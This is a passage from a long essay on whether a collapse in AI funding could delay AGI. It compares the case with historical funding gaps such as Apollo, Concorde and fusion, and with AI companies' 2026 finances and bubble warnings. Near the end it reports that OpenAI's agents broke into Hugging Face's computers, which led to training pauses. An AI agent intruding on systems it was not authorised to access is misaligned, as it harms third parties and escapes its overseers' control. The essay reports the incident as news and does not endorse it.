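Twelve Americans walked on the Moon between July 1969 and December 1972, and nobody has since. NASA's budget had peaked in the mid-1960s, before the first landing, and in 1970 the agency cancelled the last planned missions.

Loosemore and Goertzel predicted that a working AGI would set off a race between governments on the scale of Apollo. The United States wanted to reach the Moon before the Soviet Union, and once it had, the reason for most of Apollo's spending was gone. A working AGI should be much harder to abandon because it could earn money every day, whereas the Moon landings produced prestige, scientific data and 382 kilograms of rock and soil. But Apollo suggests that funding driven by rivalry may not last once the rivalry ends.

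Serious funding took about 40 years to return. President Obama cancelled an earlier attempt to go back to the Moon in 2010, and the current programme, Artemis, has cost $93 billion since 2012, according to Inverse's *Artemis 2028 Moon Landing Is On Track* (2026). Artemis II carried astronauts around the Moon in April 2026. In October, NASA (2026) confirmed plans to test the landers in Earth orbit in 2027 and to land on the Moon in 2028. If it keeps to that schedule, the gap between crewed landings will be about 56 years. Rivalry is again part of the motive, this time with China, which aims to land by 2030.

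NASA knew that people could land on the Moon and had kept many of the records, yet it has needed well over a decade of funding to try again, partly because the people who knew how to do it had retired or died. Even short gaps worry NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, who warned in The News International's *NASA restructures Artemis mission, pushing first lunar landing to 2028* that "your skills atrophy" when launches are three years apart. A long AGI winter would cause the same loss of skills among AGI researchers.

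### Supersonic passenger flight

Britain and France together developed Concorde, which could fly from New York to London in under three and a half hours, about half the usual time. Its sonic boom kept it from flying at full speed over the United States and much of Europe, which left little more than the routes from London and Paris to New York. According to Blick's *Concorde-Erbe*, production ended in 1979 after 16 aircraft. In the United States, Congress had stopped paying for a larger rival in 1971, before anyone had built one. Concorde last flew in November 2003, and airline passengers have not flown faster than sound since.

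Boom Supersonic, an American start-up, has made the most advanced attempt at a successor to Concorde. Its small test aircraft broke the sound barrier in January 2025, and did so again weeks later without an audible boom on the ground. Airlines have placed 130 orders and pre-orders for its planned airliner, Overture. But Rolls-Royce left the project in 2022 and the other large engine makers were not interested, so Boom has had to develop its own engine. New Atlas' *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (2026) reported that Boom ran the engine's core for the first time on 21 November 2026.

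Boom hopes to pay for its Overture airliner by selling a version of the engine, with more than 75% of the same parts, to generate electricity for AI data centres. The data-centre company Crusoe ordered 29 of the generators for $1.25 billion, but the deal collapsed in September 2026. Boom's founder has admitted that Overture may arrive a year or two after its target date of 2029.

Governments are helping again too. NASA's X-59, an aircraft designed to make a quieter sonic boom, first flew faster than sound in June 2026, reaching about Mach 1.1, according to AVweb's *NASA X-59 Makes First Supersonic Flight*. American regulators want to relax the ban on supersonic flight over land by mid-2027. Some money has returned, but Concorde still has no replacement 47 years after its production ended.

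### Technologies that people declined to pursue

The research group AI Impacts has collected a different set of cases, in which someone had a large incentive to pursue a technology and did not. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that it has investigated:

- geoengineering, meaning deliberate cooling of the planet
- nuclear power, in some countries
- human challenge trials, which test a vaccine by deliberately infecting volunteers

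Nanotechnology and AI winters also appear on the page, but only as plausible cases that nobody there had looked into.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looked for cases in which concern about harm to others had overcome a strong incentive. It found candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching written work, then chose a promising one to study. Its list is therefore weak evidence of how often a shortage of money stops a technology. The list also can't be used to estimate how often people resist temptation, because it leaves out the cases where they gave in.

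Geoengineering is a close parallel to the funding loop. Opponents of experiments argue that nobody has shown the method to be safe, but nobody can show that without experiments. For decades, even discussing the subject was taboo. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* says that the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and that the number of papers then rose more than twentyfold in two years. One respected person was enough to restart the discussion, but opposition still prevents most experiments.

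The same post gives a reason to doubt all three cases. The people who could have pursued these technologies might not have captured much of the value. Cleaner air from nuclear power, for instance, benefits everyone but earns the power company nothing. This is less of a concern for investors in AGI, who can charge for its work.

The four funding collapses are also hand-picked, and different examples would give a different picture. Gene therapy lost much of its support after a volunteer died in an American trial in 1999, but American regulators approved the first treatments in 2017. Virtual reality disappointed its buyers in the 1990s and attracted investors again after 2012, when a start-up called Oculus built a headset using cheap screens and motion sensors that smartphones had made common. Both recovered faster than the four larger projects, and virtual reality had the kind of outside help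 that Loosemore and Goertzel expected for AGI.

Cases like these show that a technology that demonstrably works can go without funding for decades, and that funding can return after most of a career has passed. We can't use them to estimate the probability that AGI funding would return. Nor can any of them show that funding never returns, because the longest gap is about 54 years. Someone studying fusion in 2000 might well have listed it as a permanent failure.

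### Four differences, and where AGI stands

The cases differ in ways that should affect how long a funding gap lasts. The table gives a rough judgement on four of them, and includes AGI in 2011 and now.

| Technology | Did the cost of a first working example fall? | Could small groups continue alone? | Could they sell partial success? | Was one government the only buyer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion power | Probably | Partly | Hardly | No |
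| Nuclear thermal rockets | Unclear | No | No | Nearly |
| Moon landings | Not clearly | No | No | Nearly |
| Supersonic airliners | Partly | Hardly | A little | No |
| AGI in 2011 | Probably, from an unknown level | Yes | A little | No |
| AGI now | Probably, from an unknown level | Research only | Yes | No |

Costs fell most clearly for fusion. Better superconductors now allow stronger magnets, which make smaller reactors possible. The companies estimate that they need $2.7 billion on average to build a working plant, according to Tomorrow's World Today's *Nuclear Fusion Industry Raises Nearly $4.5 Billion in 2026* (2026). The department's old plan would cost roughly $35 billion in today's money, but that covered 14 years of research, and the $2.7 billion is an untested estimate from firms that want investors.

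Nuclear power suggests why costs do not always fall. AI Impacts reports that reactors became cheaper at first as companies built more of them, but that costs stopped falling around 1970, when regulation and public opposition reduced construction. Rockets and reactors get cheaper mainly when people build more of them, so a gap in funding also stops their costs from falling. AGI is less vulnerable to this because other customers also buy the chips it uses, and cheaper computing has probably lowered the cost of a first AGI, whatever that cost is.

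Small groups mattered to fusion's recovery. In 2000 the US government was still supporting two medium-sized fusion machines, one of them at MIT. Researchers from the MIT laboratory founded Commonwealth Fusion Systems in 2018, and it raised $863 million in the latest survey year, more than any other company. No university could have kept a Moon programme going in the same way. AGI was well placed in this respect in 2011, when Goertzel's team could work on a few hundred thousand dollars a year. A small group can still do useful research, often with models that larger companies give away, but it can't afford to build a leading system, which makes AGI more like fusion than it was in 2011.

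The largest change since 2011 is that AGI's developers can sell unfinished work. Goertzel's customers paid for narrow applications that supported only part of his design, while ChatGPT and its competitors are attempts at general systems and have millions of users. None of the four technologies had anything comparable. An unfinished Moon programme is worth very little to a customer, and a fusion reactor that consumes more power than it produces can't supply the grid. Boom's generators are the nearest equivalent, but the company lost its first large order for them.

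Moon landings and nuclear rockets, which have had the longest gaps, had almost no sponsor except the American government, since the Soviet Union abandoned its own efforts. This fits the idea that a technology's funding is safer when it has many possible sponsors, but the two cases count as only one piece of evidence, because the same government cut both programmes within a few years for much the same reasons. Fusion had other sponsors, and Europe, Japan and Russia kept ITER going after the United States left. AGI already had several kinds of sponsor in 2011, all of them small, and today it has large companies and governments in more than one country.

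## Could the boom of the 2020s still end in a lasting winter before AGI exists?

AGI research now has more sponsors than nuclear rockets or Moon landings ever had. But most of them arrived in the past four years, and falling share prices in late 2026 suggest that some are reconsidering. The effect of their leaving would depend on how much work toward AGI remained for Loosemore and Goertzel's funding winter to prevent.

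### What is left to prevent

It is too late to keep every investor from believing in AGI, because some have believed in it since at least 2010, when Peter Thiel backed DeepMind. A prototype that convinces investors arguably exists as well. On 18 November 2026 Anthropic priced shares in its initial public offering at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). Investors asked for seven times as many shares as Anthropic was selling. The company was worth about $1.8 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to Mascarenhas, Reinicke and Cha's *Anthropic pares IPO gains as shares slide 5% in after-hours trading*.

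Investors could buy the shares without believing in AGI, since Anthropic already sells a popular program for writing software. People can also lose confidence in a prototype. Expert systems impressed governments and large companies in the early 1980s, but most of those sponsors had lost interest ten years later. Gary Marcus, who once ran AI research at Uber, has blamed the present boom on unsustainable economics and technological dead ends, according to Tom's Guide's *Gary Gensler warns the AI bubble is likely to burst*. If investors came to agree with him, they might again decide that AGI was infeasible. Persuading them would probably be harder than it was in the 1980s, because anyone can now test the systems at home.

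The harder target was a self-understanding AGI that could do AGI research itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) makes the nearest claim to this. It announced in September that, by its own measurements, the company had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) points out that this ratio measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

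OpenAI's other figures show how much help the intern needs. Someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI used an AI program to judge which tasks had succeeded and excluded those with an uncertain outcome.

In the same month, Anthropic reported in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Both companies have an incentive to impress investors, so an outside test is better evidence than either figure.

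Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and access to the web and extra chips for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers who had written the papers graded the results as they would conference submissions, gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

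The agents proposed much the same ideas as the human researchers, then dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats and carried on. They left more than half of the money unspent. In a repeat on one of the papers, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes.

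Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew a machine had written them. Both companies have since released stronger models. But the test is compatible with OpenAI's claim, because OpenAI's intern does well-defined tasks and Kirgis and colleagues set an open-ended task. Loosemore and Goertzel's machine would have to do both kinds of task.

More recent evidence mostly concerns code. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reported that Anthropic was also considering a rule that would require people to review decisions in some of its research and development. This suggests the company doesn't expect people to keep making all those decisions themselves.

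Tests of general ability haven't settled the matter either. The ARC Prize Foundation sets puzzles that are easy for people but hard for machines. On its newest set, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions and 99.9% with extra features OpenAI designed to help it keep track of its work. The foundation published both scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) and said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

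AI can now do much of the engineering in AI research, but there is little sign that it can choose worthwhile questions or tell when an approach has failed. A winter could still prevent a self-understanding AGI, but only if it began before anyone built AI that can do both.

### Bills that revenue does not yet cover

Anthropic's accounts are the best place to look for signs of trouble, because it had to publish them before selling shares. Its revenue reached $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, though EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) notes that the results are unaudited. Quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47%, and an operating profit of $974 million turned into an operating loss of $567 million. The company's main explanation is that it had to rent computing at short notice and at high prices, according to Nolan's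 *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million.

Anthropic's future bills are much larger. It has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing. The Standard reports that about $69.8 billion of this is due in the twelve months after September 2026 and about $447.5 billion before the end of 2030. That leaves $377.7 billion for the three and a quarter years from October 2027, or about $116 billion a year. At the end of October 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year, so it has to grow by more than 40% just to cover the computing the company has already ordered. The stated total also excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated payments, according to EconoTimes.

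OpenAI appears to be in a weaker position. It had revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter and an adjusted operating loss of about $10.9 billion, according to *A Financial AI Apocalypse Is Looming*, an opinion column on Fakti.bg. OpenAI does not yet have to publish quarterly accounts, so these figures are less reliable than Anthropic's. By these figures, its loss for every dollar of revenue fell from about $1.50 in the previous quarter to $1.09. But on 4 December shares in AI companies fell after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its own revenue targets for the fourth quarter, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026).

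Some of the industry's revenue also comes from its own investors. In a circular deal, a cloud or chip company invests in an AI laboratory, and the laboratory uses the money to buy the investor's services or chips. The investor records the purchase as revenue, which supports its share price and makes the next investment easier. Microsoft's early deal with OpenAI worked partly this way. These deals magnify growth while money is coming in, but if the laboratory stops buying, its investor loses revenue as well as the value of its stake.

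Borrowing makes this more dangerous. Anthropic warned buyers of its shares that some of its suppliers depend on outside lenders to pay for chips and buildings. If those loans became unavailable, "contracted capacity may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". The investor Ruchir Sharma, who chairs Rockefeller International, expects leases and other debts that companies keep off their balance sheets to grow by about $3 trillion over the next decade. Central banks have often ended earlier booms by raising interest rates. According to Huxiu's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026), a Chinese account of his October essay in Foreign Affairs, Sharma expects bond investors to end this one by demanding higher rates from indebted governments, which would make credit scarce for everyone.

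He thinks AI is valuable but that its benefits may take decades to appear in the economy. Businesses began buying computers in the 1950s, for example, but computers did not noticeably speed up economic growth until the internet connected them in the 1990s. A lender who wants repayment in ten years could lose everything on an investment like that. Similarly, the economist Paul Krugman writes in *After the Bubble Bursts* that AI may have large economic payoffs, though they are not yet clear in the data. He doubts that the companies paying for AI will capture enough of those payoffs. Many business users could therefore gain slowly while the investors who funded AI lose their money, as happened with fibre-optic cable.

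Warnings of a crash have become common. *European Central Bank Warns That AI Crash Is Looming* (Wilkins, 2026) reported one in August from researchers at the bank. Gary Gensler, who ran the American stock-market regulator until 2025, expects prices to fall and the economy to weaken before November 2028.

Economists at Cambridge and the London Business School put the probability of an AI bubble at 97% as of September 2026. Wilkins (2026) describes their method in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*. They had a language model score about 468,000 articles from 170 years of The Economist for signs of speculation, then compared the scores with known bubbles. Their index stood at 94% before the internet crash. But it measures what journalists were writing, and the economists themselves found that the press "cries wolf all the time". It also doesn't predict what happens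 after a bubble bursts.

Share prices had already fallen a long way by December. Krugman wrote in November that the largest cloud companies had lost 27% from their peak and that insurance against default on AI companies' bonds had become much more expensive. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, left suddenly that month, which unsettled investors further because Nvidia had been financing many of its own customers. NDTV Profit's column *The AI Trade is Done* (2026) reports that the average company that does nothing but AI had lost 53%, and predicts that the circular deals will unwind in 2027. But the main index of American chip companies was up 32% for the year on 4 December, after falling 6.4% that day.

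### How long can spending keep growing?

Even if no crash comes, spending cannot keep growing at its recent rate for long. Four technology companies planned to raise their capital spending by 77% in 2026, to about $725 billion. If their spending kept growing at that rate, it would reach about $7.1 trillion in 2030, more than a fifth of current annual US economic output. They could not fund that without an enormous increase in revenue.

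Chips and electricity would probably run short before the money did. Chip factories, power stations and transmission lines take years to build, and the suppliers who build them risk heavy losses if demand disappears. Anthropic has considered that AI progress might level off because of limits on energy or chips, or for other reasons, but thinks this unlikely because it sees no flattening so far, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. That is weak reassurance, because growth can look steady until a shortage begins. OpenAI expected its spending on computing to grow more slowly from about 2028.

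A ceiling on spending would be very different from a winter. If the four companies held their spending at the 2026 level for ever, they would still buy more computing power every year as chips improved. Progress might slow considerably, since developers have relied on growing budgets as well as cheaper chips, but no laboratory would have to close.

Investors have already paid for future growth. At $1.8 trillion, Anthropic was worth about 22 times its yearly revenue at the October rate. That price depends on rapid growth, so its shares could collapse if revenue merely levelled off. Lenders might then refuse to finance even data centres that would have made sense under less ambitious plans. A limit on chips or power around 2030 could therefore start a crash even if AI systems were still improving.

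### What customers already pay for

The accounts that worry investors also contain the best evidence against a lasting collapse. Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). In September 2026, it had more than 11,900 customers who had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from more than 950 a year earlier, and about 250 of them had brought in at least $10 million. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had a year before.

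Anthropic's losses are also less alarming than they look. Most of its $23.3 billion net loss for the third quarter was a paper loss on notes that investors can convert into shares. Under accounting rules, these notes cost the company more on paper as its value rises. Anthropic also had an operating loss, but it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion without $2 billion of charges for matching employees' gifts to charity. On 30 September, before it sold shares to the public, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice the commitments due in the following year.

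These customers make the present different from 1987. Some of them may decide that Claude costs more than it saves, as most buyers of expert systems did, but so far they have increased their spending after trying it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, accounted for 4.5% of all public contributions on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Programmers who use it every day can judge whether it is worth the price.

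The revenue could still fall quickly. Some customers are start-ups that depend on investors' money, and Sharma expects a crash to close many of the roughly 70,000 AI start-ups. Large companies can also cancel software during a recession. Krugman thinks a burst bubble would almost certainly cause one, followed by several years of high unemployment. A recession might encourage some firms to replace workers with AI, but most firms would have less to spend.

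Rivalry between countries is another source of money. NDTV Profit's columnist counts China's lead in freely available AI models among the reasons that Western AI companies will have a bad 2027. That lead is also a reason to expect AGI research to continue even if those companies fail. Anthropic has argued that if one laboratory stopped work alone, this would only change who leads, and the same should be true if one went bankrupt. Governments have often increased spending when they feared falling behind, as several did after Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, and they can do so even when share prices are falling.

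Government support has limits. A government can pay for better weapons or surveillance without paying for AGI, and rivalry can fade, as it did after the Moon landings. But as long as two or more governments think advanced AI matters to their security, each will find it hard to stop while another continues.

### Earlier forecasts of a new winter

Observers have expected the end of this boom before. In November 2021, The Next Web's *The AGI hype train is running out of steam* reported that Silicon Valley was losing interest in AGI. It relied mainly on Peter Thiel, who said that Elon Musk had stopped talking about AGI and that Larry Page had gone to Fiji. It also described critics' fears of another AI winter but did not estimate how likely one was. OpenAI released ChatGPT a year later, and the largest investments in AI followed.

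Thiel may have been right about the mood, but the mood of a few prominent investors can be a poor guide to the next few years. OpenAI was developing the models behind ChatGPT throughout the period when Musk was supposedly bored with AGI.

In March 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4, an AI governance researcher made a more exact forecast: a 5% chance of an AI winter by 2030, defined as a fall of at least half in yearly global investment in AI. The researcher based this mainly on the belief that AI systems would keep getting more useful, but also considered other causes of a winter, including legislation, accidents, war and a severe recession. The researcher expected to probably lose their job in a winter, but thought one would be far better than some of the alternatives because humanity was unprepared for very powerful AI.

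Investment has grown enormously since then, so the forecast has held up so far, but it has more than three years to run. With lenders nervous and share prices falling, a 5% chance of a drop that large now looks low.

The forecaster later conceded that such a drop might not deserve to count as a winter. Halving the $725 billion that the four technology companies planned to spend in 2026 would leave about $362 billion, a little less than the $410 billion they spent in 2025, when few people thought AI was short of money. The forecaster also found that companies' investment in AI had apparently fallen by 49% between 2014 and 2015. That almost meets the definition, but it happened during the machine-learning boom, and hardly anyone now remembers it as a setback.

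### What would survive a fall of 90%?

Suppose instead that spending on AI fell by 90% and never recovered. That would be much worse than the fall of about a third in worldwide chip sales after the internet boom. Anthropic's spending on computing gives a rough idea of what would be left. It rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026 from the same months of 2025. That implies a nine-month total of about $18.8 billion, or $25 billion a year at the same rate.

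| | 2026 | After a 90% fall | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's yearly spending on computing | About $25 billion | $2.5 billion | $433 million in 2023 |
| Anthropic's staff | About 5,300 | 530 | 33 people in Goertzel's 2010 plan |
| Capital spending by four technology companies | About $725 billion | About $73 billion | About $410 billion in 2025 |

Anthropic would still have nearly six times as much money for computing as it had in 2023, when it was already building some of the world's most capable language models. It would have 16 times as many people as Goertzel wanted, although not all of them do research.

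In a real crash, a company short of money would try to keep serving its paying customers and would cut research that might not earn anything for years. Suppose research lost 99% of its money while the rest of the business lost less. If half of Anthropic's present spending on computing goes to research, which is only a guess, research would still have $125 million a year. That is slightly more than the lower limit on GPT-4's training cost, and the same result costs much less today. One laboratory could therefore still train a large model every year or so, but it could no longer afford many of the failed experiments that usually come before a successful one.

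Some laboratories would close. Google and Meta could fund theirs from advertising, as Google did for DeepMind when investors had little interest in AGI, but even they are less secure than they were. According to analyses cited by Fakti.bg, the largest technology companies have at times spent more on capital investment than their businesses generate in cash, and so have begun to rely on borrowing. Sharma expects a few companies to survive, carry the technology forward and hold a stronger position than they do now.

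Estimating how long such a fall would delay AGI requires inventing the most important number, which is how far AGI's cost exceeds today's largest project budget. Suppose a self-understanding AGI would cost 100 times that budget, and money is the only obstacle. If the cost kept falling at the recent rate of about 78% a year, today's budget would be enough in about three years. If a crash cut the budget to a tenth, the cost would have to fall a thousandfold, which would take about 21 or 22 years if it fell by only 27% a year.

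In this example, the crash would delay AGI by almost two decades, which is longer than either AI winter in the usual chronology but shorter than the 36 years fusion went without serious funding. If AGI needed 10,000 times today's budget, the wait after a crash would be about 36 years. It would be even longer if AGI required very large experiments or if its cost stopped falling too soon.

The budget would also have to stay low throughout. Railways, electricity and the internet, which Gensler offers as precedents for an AI crash, all attracted new investment after their first investors lost money, because people wanted to use them. People already use AI, but AGI does not yet exist for them to use. After a crash, investors could keep paying for chatbots and programming tools but refuse to pay for anything more general, as they did in the 1990s, when they funded narrow AI. This would be the most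 plausible form of a lasting winter. It would be harder to sustain now than in the 1990s, because the companies selling today's tools improve them largely by making them more general.

### Halts by law or by choice

Legal limits on AI, as well as lost faith in the technology, could stop the money. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 4.4% in early November 2026 after voters in the midterm elections backed limits on data centres. Even investors who still believed in the technology had reason to sell if they expected the law to make it harder to build the data centres that AI companies need.

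Some laboratories have also slowed down deliberately. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, then for two weeks paused one kind of training on the latest models it intended to release. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after further incidents. According to Reuters, it also shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

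Such a pause can leave a company's total computing almost unchanged, because the company has a strong reason to keep using chips it has already paid for. OpenAI reported that it restricted work on Astra on 7 August because the model might be dangerously good at attacking computer systems. In the following week, the computing used for one type of training on Astra and similar models fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved about 85% of the freed computing to other models, so the total hardly changed.

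*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called in September for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for slower development. His company wants a system that would let laboratories in several countries slow down or pause together and check that the others were doing so.

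The slowdown that Pachocki and Amodei want is close to the opposite of a funding winter. They want it because they think AGI might work too soon, whereas a winter happens when investors decide it won't work. During a pause of this kind, researchers keep their jobs, companies keep their chips, and investors wait for permission to continue. Research could resume within weeks of a decision to allow it. After a funding winter, the field would have to rebuild its teams and win back its sponsors' trust.

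A long pause could still lead to a crash. Anthropic's commitments of $69.8 billion in twelve months would remain if it stopped training new models, and its suppliers have their own loans to repay. Anthropic could probably meet the bills for a year or two by selling its existing models and using its reserves. If the pause lasted longer, investors who still believed in AGI might decide they would never earn anything from it. They would then have the same reason to withdraw as the venture capitalists in Prague, who objected to the length of the wait.
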